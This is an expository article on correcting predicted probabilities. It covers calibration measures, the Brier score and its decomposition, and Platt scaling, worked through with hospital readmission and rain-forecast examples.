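# Platt scaling, Venn-Abers calibration and the Brier score: correcting predicted probabilities and choosing among the corrections

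## Scores, probabilities and calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that may or may not happen, such as rain tomorrow, a loan default or a patient's return to hospital. Calibration is the agreement between these numbers and how often the events happen. When a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, its users can often correct them without changing the model. Two ways to do this are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and Venn-Abers calibration, which fits a step function twice. The Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, is often used to choose between them.

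A hypothetical hospital model estimates each patient's chance of readmission within a month. It sorts 1,000 patients into three groups, and a month later the hospital counts the readmissions.

| Stated probability | Patients | Readmitted | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 40% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The model ranks patients in the right order, since those with higher predicted probabilities returned more often. But the probabilities are too high throughout. They add up to 330 expected readmissions, and the actual number was 200.

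The number a model gives a case before anyone corrects it is the score, and a higher score means that the event is more likely. In the hospital the scores are already probabilities, but they need not be. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, produces a signed distance from the boundary between two classes, which can be any number at all. Write Y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and P for the stated probability. The forecasts are calibrated if

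E(Y | P) = P,

which means that among the cases with stated probability p, the event happens in a share p. The hospital model fails at all three of its values.

A single case cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but over many days with that forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them. The UK Met Office explained this to the public in a passage that the survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes.

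### Ranking well and being right

Statisticians call the ability to rank cases discrimination, and usually measure it by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the hospital's 200 readmitted patients with each of the 800 others gives 160,000 pairs. The model orders 115,200 of them correctly and ties on 33,600, for an AUC of 0.825. The AUC would be the same whether the model gave the top group 80% or 60%, because it depends only on how the scores rank the patients.

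Such gaps occur in practice, and some are much wider. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model chose 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, stated its chance of resolving each one, and then tried. Its probabilities averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. It solved three of the eight problems to which it gave probabilities between 0.80 and 0.89. Its AUC was still 0.714, though this is a rough figure because there were only nine successes and several were linked problems solved by one argument. The overconfidence is clearer, because the 95% interval for the success rate reaches only 18.5%.

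Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give a medical example with far more data in *Calibration*. Two British models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation study of 2 million patients, their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776 respectively. NICE Framingham therefore ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing between the models by AUC would have picked the one that selects nearly twice as many men.

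A forecaster can also be calibrated without distinguishing between patients. Suppose it ignores the hospital's records and gives every patient the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, here 20%. Exactly 20% of the patients return, so the forecaster is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. Such a forecast might help the hospital plan its beds for the month, but it doesn't help decide which patients need a home visit.

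Calibration is also weaker than knowing each case's true probability. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a cancer model that assigns a group of people a risk of 60%. Everyone in one half of the group might have cancer, while only 20% of the other half does. The average is 60%, so the model is calibrated, but its estimate is off by 40 percentage points for each half. A correction that uses only the score cannot fix this, because both halves have the same score. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes calibrating a score as estimating the probability of the event given that score, whereas ideally one would know the probability given everything observed about the case. The mean squared gap between these two probabilities is the grouping loss, and reducing it takes a better model. Van Calster and colleagues consider a model that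 is right for every combination of patient characteristics a utopian goal and advise against aiming for it.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, it plots the share of cases in which the event happened (vertical axis) against the average stated probability (horizontal axis). Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mark probabilities that were too high, as all three of the hospital's would be. Silva Filho and colleagues draw a reliability diagram from a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, a share of 53%, so the point for that bin lies above the diagonal. But 15 forecasts of about 45% imply roughly seven rainy days, only one fewer than occurred, so a bin this small proves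 little.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between stated and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed share in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. For the hospital this is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the measure popular for neural networks with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

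The ECE has two well-known faults. The first is that its value depends on the bins, a complaint that *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) repeats from many earlier authors. Wide bins let overestimates cancel underestimates, and narrow bins hold so few cases that chance alone creates gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) avoids the choice by drawing the diagram with a fitting method that derives the bins from the data. The second fault is that the ECE does not measure discrimination, whatever bins are used, so the forecaster who gives every patient 20% has an ECE of zero and scores better than the hospital's model.

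A measure that scores each forecast against its own outcome needs no bins and does not have this blind spot. One such measure is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log loss = −[Y ln P + (1 − Y) ln(1 − P)],

averaged over the cases, where lower is better. A readmission forecast at 80% costs 0.22 and one forecast at 10% costs 2.30. The hospital model averages 0.430 and the base-rate forecaster 0.500, so the log loss puts the two in the sensible order. Its penalty has no ceiling. If the forecaster gave probability 0 to something that then happened, the loss is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a real instance among day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017, where the Korean Space Weather Agency's mean log loss was infinite.

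### Correcting probabilities after training

Models can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older neural network with a 110-layer one on the same image-recognition task. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They suggest that training keeps making a network more confident even after it classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, because greater confidence still lowers its log loss on those cases.

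Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, tend to predict probabilities that are too close to the middle. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, a forest can predict a probability of 0 only if every tree votes 0, so noise in a few trees pulls the average towards the middle. The direction of the error can vary, though. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for deep vein thrombosis with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, and found that the random forest overestimated risk in part of its range while the support vector machine underestimated it.

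A sound model can also be miscalibrated when it is used in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model built where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer.

Post-hoc calibration corrects a model's output after training, without changing the model. It uses a calibrator, a rule fitted on cases with known outcomes that turns a score into a corrected probability. The simplest calibrator for the hospital would replace 80% with 60%, 40% with 20% and 10% with 4%. On the 1,000 patients in the table, this lowers the ECE from 0.13 to zero and the log loss from 0.430 to 0.369.

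The AUC stays at 0.825 because this rule is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always receives a higher corrected probability. As *proxymate* (2026) shows, if h is strictly increasing, then h(a) > h(b) exactly when a > b, so every pair of cases keeps its order, and the AUC depends only on that order. A nurse who visits the 200 highest-risk patients would visit the same people before and after the correction, but a nurse who visits everybody above 30% would see 500 patients before the correction and 200 after.

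A rule that never reverses the order of two scores can still give them the same probability, and such ties can shift the AUC a little. In the extreme case, every score gets the same probability. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a large comparison of calibrators, that predicting the base rate for every case is the easiest way to calibrate any model. This is the base-rate forecaster again, which is roughly calibrated but has no discrimination. Calibration cannot fix a model that ranks poorly. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) accordingly treats discrimination as the property that is hard to improve and calibration as the fixable one.

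The hospital's improvement looks better than it should, because the same 1,000 patients were used both to correct the probabilities and to test them. In practice, the calibrator is fitted on a calibration set, a collection of cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. These cases are kept separate because a model does better on its training cases than on new ones. Suppose that 95% of the hospital model's training patients with a score of 80% had returned. A calibrator fitted on them would raise 80% to 95%, when the right figure for new patients is 60%. According to the scikit-learn guide, a calibrator fitted on training cases pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should.

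Keeping cases back leaves fewer for training the model. Cross-validation is a common way to avoid this. The analyst divides the data into, say, three parts, trains the model on two, scores the third, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Every case then has a score from a model that was not trained on it, and those scores can be used to train the calibrator. To judge whether the correction helped, the analyst needs a test set of further cases that were not used to train the model or the calibrator.

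Many analysts choose the calibrator with the lowest Brier score on the test set. Suppose the hospital tries Platt scaling and Venn-Abers calibration, and Platt scaling scores lower on a few hundred test patients. The argument for adopting it has three steps. First, its lower score on those patients indicates that it would also score lower on average over all future patients. Second, a lower average means that its probabilities are closer to the patients' true chances of readmission. Third, probabilities closer to the true chances give better results in every use, whether the hospital is estimating how many beds it will need or deciding which patients a nurse should visit.

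## What the Brier score measures

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and what happens. Write q for the stated probability and Y for the outcome, 1 or 0 as before. Over n cases,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (q − Y)²,

and lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over the hospital's 1,000 patients, the model scores 0.137. The forecaster who gives everyone 20% scores 0.160, and the model scores 0.115 after correction, so the Brier score ranks the three in the same order as the log loss.

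Unlike the log loss, the Brier score is bounded, with a maximum of 1 for any single forecast. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 forecasts, eight of which gave the event a probability of zero. The event happened in two of those eight cases, which makes the log loss infinite, but the Brier score is an unremarkable 0.199.

### Brier's proposal and its variants

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had long argued about how to score forecasts. One complaint was that a forecaster could get a better score by forecasting something other than what he believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

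Brier's formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible class of outcome. With two classes, a forecast of 80% for rain is also a forecast of 20% for no rain. Both gaps are the same size, so the total is twice the score defined above and runs from 0 to 2. Brier illustrated the formula with ten real forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. They scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. On the scale from 0 to 1, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

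Both versions are still in use. Researchers usually keep the sum for models that choose among many classes and drop it for yes-or-no events. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) multiplies the binary score by 4 so that a forecaster who always says 50% scores 1.

| Convention | Range | Always saying 50% | Hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|
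| Binary | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.137 |
| Summed over two classes | 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.274 |
| Binary, times 4 | 0 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.548 |

A few authors also put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. The choice of convention never changes which of two forecasters does better, but a reader who misses it can misjudge a score by a factor of four. Scores below are binary unless stated otherwise.

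### Distance from the true probability

Suppose an event has true probability p. With probability p it happens and the forecast costs (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it doesn't and the forecast costs q². The expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the last step adds and subtracts p². Averaging over all cases gives

E(q − Y)² = E(q − p)² + E p(1 − p).

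The term E(q − p)² is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the true ones. The term E p(1 − p) is due to chance and does not contain q, so even a forecaster who knew every true probability could not reduce it. If rain has a true probability of 60%, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.28, of which 0.04 comes from the error in the forecast and 0.24 from chance.

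The distance is zero only when q = p, so the expected score is lowest only there. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Brier wrote that anyone who tried to beat his score with unjustified zeros and ones would be "fooling nobody but himself". If the Weather Bureau had instead graded forecasters on the absolute difference between q and Y, they could have improved their expected scores by exaggerating. When rain has a true probability of 60%, an honest forecast of 60% would average 0.48 on that score, and a forecast of 100% would average only 0.40. With squared differences, the honest forecast averages 0.24 and the exaggerated one 0.40.

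The identity also supports the second step of the argument for choosing a calibrator by its Brier score. When two forecasters are judged on the same cases, chance adds the same amount to both expected scores, so the scores differ only by the difference in the forecasters' mean squared distances from the truth. A lower expected score on the same cases therefore means probabilities closer to the truth, provided that closeness means squared distance. Squaring gives small errors little weight. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* that being off by 10 percentage points in either direction adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability.

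The "true probability" depends on the information used to define it. A patient's chance of readmission given her age, for example, is different from her chance given her full record. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that the identity holds for any body of information that includes whatever the forecaster used. Suppose half of all patients have a risk of 90%, the other half have a risk of 10%, and a forecaster gives everyone 50%. The expected score is 0.25. If the information doesn't distinguish the two halves, 50% is the true probability for every patient and the whole 0.25 is chance. With information that does distinguish them, 0.16 is distance and 0.09 is chance. Richer information moves the same amount from chance to distance for every forecaster, so the difference between two forecasters' distances stays the same.

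The forecaster who says 50% is perfectly calibrated, so the whole 0.16 is grouping loss, which no calibrator can reduce. The best calibrator replaces each score with the probability of the event given that score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that any other calibrator's expected Brier score exceeds the best one's by the mean squared difference between their outputs. So if an analyst applies Platt scaling and Venn-Abers calibration to the same model, the method with the lower expected Brier score is closer to the best calibrator.

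### Murphy's decomposition

Nobody can observe true probabilities, but anyone can count how often an event followed a given forecast. The meteorologist Allan Murphy used these counts to split the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose the forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities q_k, and states each of them n_k times. Let o_k be the share of those occasions on which the event happened, and ō the base rate. Then

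Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three parts are the calibration error, the resolution and the uncertainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves the decomposition in two steps. Within each group of equal forecasts, the algebra of the previous section applies with o_k in place of p, so the average squared error is (q_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). The average of o_k(1 − o_k) over the groups equals the uncertainty, ō(1 − ō), minus the resolution, which is the variance of the o_k.

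Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on six of them. The forecaster gives a 20% chance on each of ten other days, and it rains on two of them.

| Stated probability | Days | Rainy | Observed share | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |

The costs add up to 4.4 over 20 days, for a Brier score of 0.22. It rained on 40% of the days.

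- The calibration error is 0.02. On half the days the forecast was 0.2 too high, and half of 0.2² is 0.02.
- The resolution is 0.04. The observed shares, 0.6 and 0.2, each lie 0.2 from the base rate. Resolution lowers the score, because it measures how far the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones.
- The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is what a forecaster would score by saying 40% every day.

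The score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the calibration error would be zero and the score would be 0.20.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) gives a shorter way to calculate the same numbers. It uses only the Brier scores of the original forecasts (0.22), the recalibrated forecasts (0.20) and a constant forecast of the base rate (0.24). The calibration error is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, and the resolution is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

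The refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution, here 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. It is the Brier score that would remain after perfect calibration. Part of it is grouping loss, and the rest is chance.

The terminology varies. Murphy called the calibration error "reliability", so lower reliability is better in his terms. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) uses "refinement" differently, to mean the variance of the forecasts. Recent statistical papers often use "miscalibration" and "discrimination" instead of "reliability" and "resolution".

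The decomposition is useful because a correction can improve one part and damage another, and the calibration error alone would not show the damage. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined histogram binning, which an earlier paper had recommended for image classifiers because it gave the lowest calibration error. The method sorts each class's predicted probabilities into bins and replaces them with the observed frequency in the bin. Resin applied it without rescaling the results to add up to one, as the earlier paper had advised. On a data set with ten classes, averaged over seven models and multiplied by 100, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.009. But the resolution also fell, from 8.28 to 7.18, and the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.78 to 1.83. The share of images classified correctly dropped from 95% to 89%.

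### Common misreadings

One set of forecasts can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated, even though people often take a low score as a sign of good calibration. In the rain example, the uncorrected forecasts score 0.22 with a calibration error of 0.02, while forecasting 40% every day scores a worse 0.24 with no calibration error. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the scale as running from perfect calibration at 0 to complete miscalibration at 1, but a score of 0 also requires the forecaster to know every outcome in advance. Someone who says 50% before each toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25.

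Hoessly tested several such misreadings by simulation. Each run generated true risks for 300 or 1,000 people, drew outcomes from those risks, and scored a set of predictions. In two settings the risks came from models fitted to an American health survey, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Perfect predictions of smoking, equal to the true risks, had a median Brier score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone had a median of 0.064. The osteoporosis predictions put the average risk at about 17%, more than double the real figure, but still scored far better than the perfect smoking predictions.

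The Brier score depends on the base rate, ō. Predicting the base rate for everybody gives a score of ō(1 − ō), which is 0.25 when half the people have the condition and only about 0.065 when 7% do. Scores for rare events are low almost automatically, so comparing scores from different data sets is a poor way to compare models.

Brier scores from different populations can be misleading to compare even when the base rates match. Hoessly compared two populations in which half the people had the event on average. In one, the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179. In the other, the risks lay closer to 50%, and perfect predictions scored worse, at 0.200. Outcomes are harder to predict when most risks are near 50%, so chance adds more to the score.

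On a single data set, the lower of two scores is much better evidence, though it can still be lower by luck, especially with few cases. Even without luck, the model with the lower score may not be the one a user would want. Hoessly borrows an example in which an event has a 10% chance, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The first model rules the event out, but its expected Brier score is lower (0.1000 against 0.1125) because 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. If the event is a dangerous disease, most doctors would prefer the prediction of 25%. The log loss also favours that prediction, because a forecast of 0% has an infinite expected log loss.

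The score also doesn't depend on whether errors are in the same direction. With true risks spread evenly, Hoessly compared predictions that were 10 percentage points too high with predictions that were randomly 10 points too high or too low. Both sets had a median score of 0.176. But for 1,000 people, the first set overstated the expected number of events by about 95, while the errors in the second roughly cancelled out.

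### The Brier skill score

Forecasters often adjust for the base rate by reporting the Brier skill score,

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of a reference forecast).

A skill of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means the forecast scores the same as the reference, and a negative value means it scores worse. The usual reference is the base rate of the sample, which makes the skill equal to the difference between resolution and calibration error, divided by uncertainty. The rain forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.22/0.24 = 0.08, and saying 60% instead of 80% would double it to 0.17. Correction raises the hospital model's skill from 0.14 to 0.28.

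The bad osteoporosis predictions have a skill score of only about 0.02, which reflects how poor they are. Skill scores from different data sets are still not directly comparable, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others with the same base rate. Hoessly's median scores imply that predictions equal to the true risks have a skill of about 0.33 when risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 0.17 for osteoporosis and 0.13 for smoking. A smoking model with a skill of 0.12 would therefore be close to the best possible, even though its score looks low.

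A skill score at or below zero does not prove that predictions are worthless. When Hoessly simulated samples of 300 people with risks between 0 and 20%, in 6% of the samples predicting each person's true risk scored worse than predicting the base rate for everyone. The base rate has a small unfair advantage because the analyst computes it from the outcomes, which no forecaster knew beforehand.

The choice of reference can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Siegert considers the overall average a poor reference for data with seasons or trends. For example, a forecaster who knows only the month will beat the yearly average at predicting frost. He suggests comparing with whatever forecast people would use if the one under test were unavailable.

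### Estimating the parts from few cases

The ten days in the rain example are too few to show that the right forecast was 60%. If the true probability of rain were 60% on each day, exactly six of the ten days would be rainy only about a quarter of the time. In every other case, a forecaster who correctly said 60% would appear miscalibrated. Squaring makes deviations in either direction positive, so they do not cancel out, and the estimated calibration error is too high on average.

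Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, worked out the consequences. The standard formulas overestimate the calibration error, underestimate the uncertainty, and can miss the resolution in either direction. No decomposition can be free of bias, but theirs has less of it. Their correction subtracts from the calibration error an estimate of what chance alone would produce:

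(1/n) Σ n_k × o_k(1 − o_k) / (n_k − 1),

summed over groups with at least two cases. They subtract the same amount from the resolution, and then add ō(1 − ō)/(n − 1) to both the resolution and the uncertainty.

For the rain forecaster, the amount to subtract is 0.022, slightly more than the calibration error of 0.020. The corrected calibration error is −0.002, the resolution 0.030 and the uncertainty 0.253. The first and last values are impossible, because calibration error is a squared distance, which can't be negative, and the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event can't exceed 0.25. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, notes that the correction can produce such values and suggests a way to prevent them. Here, the negative calibration error shows that twenty days give no real evidence of miscalibration. The hospital has 1,000 patients in three groups, and the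 same correction only lowers its calibration error from 0.0218 to 0.0214.

Siegert also tried both versions on simulated forecasts whose true calibration error was 0.034. With 250 forecasts in each trial, the standard estimate was too high by 0.003 on average and the corrected one too low by 0.001. The bias matters more when the forecasts are already nearly calibrated. In Siegert's other test, on ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm weather in Dresden, the correction cut the estimated calibration error by more than half, from 0.0009 to 0.0004.

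Too many groups cause the same problem as too few cases. If a model gives every patient a different probability, each group holds one patient and each observed share is 0 or 1. The formula then counts the whole score as calibration error, as if a perfect correction could predict every outcome. Analysts therefore merge nearby probabilities into bins, but the three parts may then not add up exactly to the score.

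The bias also affects estimates of how much recalibration would help. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the standard decomposition overstates how well recalibrated forecasts could score. The 0.20 in the rain example has this bias because the 60% came from the same ten days it was scored on. The total of 0.22 does not, because the average score on cases that played no part in making the forecasts is an unbiased estimate of the expected score, however few the cases. With only twenty cases, though, the estimate can be far off.

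## Platt scaling

Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)).

The analyst fits A and B on the calibration set. When A is negative, p rises with the score s along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that approaches 0 for low scores and 1 for high scores. The curve crosses 50% at s = −B/A.

The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. Rearranging the formula gives

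ln(p / (1 − p)) = −As − B,

so Platt scaling makes the corrected log-odds a straight line in the score, with slope −A.

### Origin in support vector machines

Platt (1999) introduced the method in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. A support vector machine's score is a distance, not a probability. Platt wanted probabilities because a classifier's output is often one input to a larger decision. For example, a speech recogniser combines uncertain classifications of individual sounds to identify a word.

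Researchers could already train a similar classifier to give probabilities directly, but it lacked one advantage of a support vector machine, which is quick to use because it calculates its scores from only some of its training cases. Platt kept the support vector machine unchanged and fitted a curve to its scores afterwards to get probabilities.

Before Platt, Vapnik had estimated probabilities with a sum of cosines, which meant solving a system of equations for every new case. Hastie and Tibshirani fitted a normal distribution to the scores in each class, with the same variance for both. This also gives a sigmoid, but they fixed it to cross 50% at a score of 0, which left only one parameter to fit. A more flexible version gave each class its own variance, but then the probability could start to fall as the score rose. Platt fitted the sigmoid directly, with both parameters free. On three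 data sets, the resulting probabilities were about as good as those from the classifiers trained to produce probabilities, and neither approach was better on all three.

Platt also warned against fitting the sigmoid on the cases used to train the support vector machine. Training pushes many of their scores to exactly 1 or −1, the edges of the margin around the boundary, and the scores of new cases do not cluster there in the same way. He suggested either holding back 30% of the data to fit the sigmoid or using three-fold cross-validation.

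The method works on any score, and analysts soon applied it to other models. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression on a range of models. Boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after correction.

### Fitting the curve

The analyst chooses the A and B that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. With outcomes of 0 and 1, this is ordinary logistic regression with the score as the only predictor. Platt's version replaces the outcomes with slightly softer targets t and minimises

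−Σ [t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)].

If the event happened in k+ of the calibration cases and did not happen in the other k−, the targets are

- t = (k+ + 1)/(k+ + 2) for cases in which it happened, and
- t = 1/(k− + 2) for cases in which it did not.

These fractions come from Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and then sees an event happen in all k+ of k+ trials. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it happens next time is (k+ + 1)/(k+ + 2). The upper target is likewise below 1 because a positive outcome in the calibration set does not guarantee that a new case with the same score will also be positive. The adjustment shrinks as data accumulate. With three positive cases the upper target is 0.8, and with the hospital's 200 readmissions it would be 0.995.

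Suppose six calibration cases have scores 1 to 6 and outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Three are positive and three are negative, so the targets are 0.8 for the positives and 0.2 for the negatives.

| Score | Outcome | Softened target | Probability, softened targets | Probability, raw outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
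| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 7 | new case | | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Both curves cross 50% at a score of 3.5, but the slope is about 0.54 with softened targets and 1.21 with raw outcomes. The raw-outcome curve gives a new case with a score of 7 a probability of 99%, which is very confident for a curve based on six cases.

Softening matters even more when the scores separate the outcomes perfectly. If the six outcomes were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, a steeper curve would always fit the raw outcomes better, so the slope would grow without limit and the curve would approach a step from 0 to 1. With softened targets, the slope is about 0.75.

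Platt's probabilities can fall outside the range between the two softened targets, although Vovk and colleagues state that they always lie within it. In the table, the new case with a score of 7 gets 0.87, although the upper target is 0.8. With perfectly separated outcomes, even the calibration case with a score of 6 gets 0.87. This happens because the curve is fitted to the targets but continues past them towards 0 and 1. Vovk and colleagues also say, correctly, that Platt scaling never has an infinite log loss, because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.

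Softening the targets has a small drawback. At the best fit, the probabilities on the calibration set add up to the sum of the targets. With raw outcomes, that sum is the number of events that happened, but with softened targets it can differ when events are rare and there is little data. If one of ten cases is positive, the targets are 0.67 and 0.09, and the fitted probabilities add up to about 1.5 events instead of one. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, they would add up to 200.01 readmissions instead of the actual 200.

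### Repairing the algorithm

Platt published pseudocode for the fit, and many programmers used it. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, found several faults in it. One was a bug that made the code use the last case's target for every case when it added up the loss. The search method could also fail to reach the minimum.

The other faults came from rounding. If A = −64, B = 0 and s = 1, then 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. A computer that first rounds p to 1 and then subtracts gets exactly 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Platt's code dealt with this by setting the logarithm of 0 to −200. Lin and colleagues avoided the subtraction altogether. Writing z for As + B, the loss on one case equals

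- tz + ln(1 + exp(−z)) if z is at least 0, and
- (t − 1)z + ln(1 + exp(z)) if z is negative.

The two expressions are algebraically equal, but with this choice the computer never takes the exponential of a large positive number or the logarithm of 0.

They also proved that the total loss is convex in A and B, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Unless every score is the same, exactly one pair of values gives the lowest loss. They could therefore use Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where its minimum lies, then moves there. If a step doesn't lower the loss enough, the algorithm halves the step and tries again.

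They fixed the bug in Platt's algorithm and compared it with this one on 110 fitting problems from each of two data sets. On the first, both reached the same loss. On the second, Platt's algorithm produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem and ended with a slightly higher loss, 158.62 against 157.83. The new algorithm had no overflows. It has been part of LIBSVM, a popular library for support vector machines, since version 2.6.

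### Why a sigmoid

A sigmoid is exactly the right curve if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the two distributions have the same variance. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, give the derivation. Let the scores have mean m₁ when the event happens, mean m₀ when it doesn't, and variance σ² in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the event given the score are the overall odds times the ratio of the two densities at s. Taking logarithms,

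log-odds given s = ln(ō / (1 − ō)) + [(s − m₀)² − (s − m₁)²] / 2σ²,

where ō is the base rate. When the squares are multiplied out, the two s² terms cancel, which leaves

log-odds given s = ln(ō / (1 − ō)) + ((m₁ − m₀)/σ²) × (s − (m₀ + m₁)/2).

This is a straight line in s, as Platt scaling assumes. The slope is the distance between the two means divided by the variance, so the curve is steep when the scores separate the classes well.

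Suppose patients who return to hospital have scores averaging 2, the others have scores averaging 0, and both groups have a variance of 1. The slope is then 2. If half of all patients return, the curve crosses 50% at a score of 1, midway between the means. If only 20% return, the slope is still 2, but the curve crosses 50% at 1.69 because a patient needs a higher score to outweigh the lower base rate.

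If the variances differ, the s² terms don't cancel and the log-odds follow a parabola. This is why the earlier method with two variances could give lower probabilities to higher scores.

Normal scores are sufficient but not necessary, because only the ratio of the two densities matters. The scores Platt looked at were far from normal. Their densities appeared to be exponential, and the logarithm of the ratio of two exponentials is also linear in s. According to the scikit-learn guide, the equal-variance condition can fail when one class is much rarer than the other, and the sigmoid is recommended mainly for small samples, and for underconfident models whose calibration errors are similar for high and low outputs.

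### Raw probabilities or log-odds

Many models already output a probability q, and the analyst can use either q or its log-odds as the score in Platt's formula. The two options produce different families of curves.

With log-odds as the score, the correction is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a ln(q / (1 − q)) + c.

If the model is already calibrated, the best correction is to leave its probabilities unchanged. The method can do this because setting a = 1 and c = 0 gives p = q. In practice, the fitted slope will be close to 1 but not exactly 1, because the calibration set is finite.

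With q itself as the score, the correction is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aq + c.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side lies between c and a + c. The log-odds of q are unbounded, so no choice of a and c gives p = q for every q. Kull and colleagues point out that this version can make a perfectly calibrated model worse.

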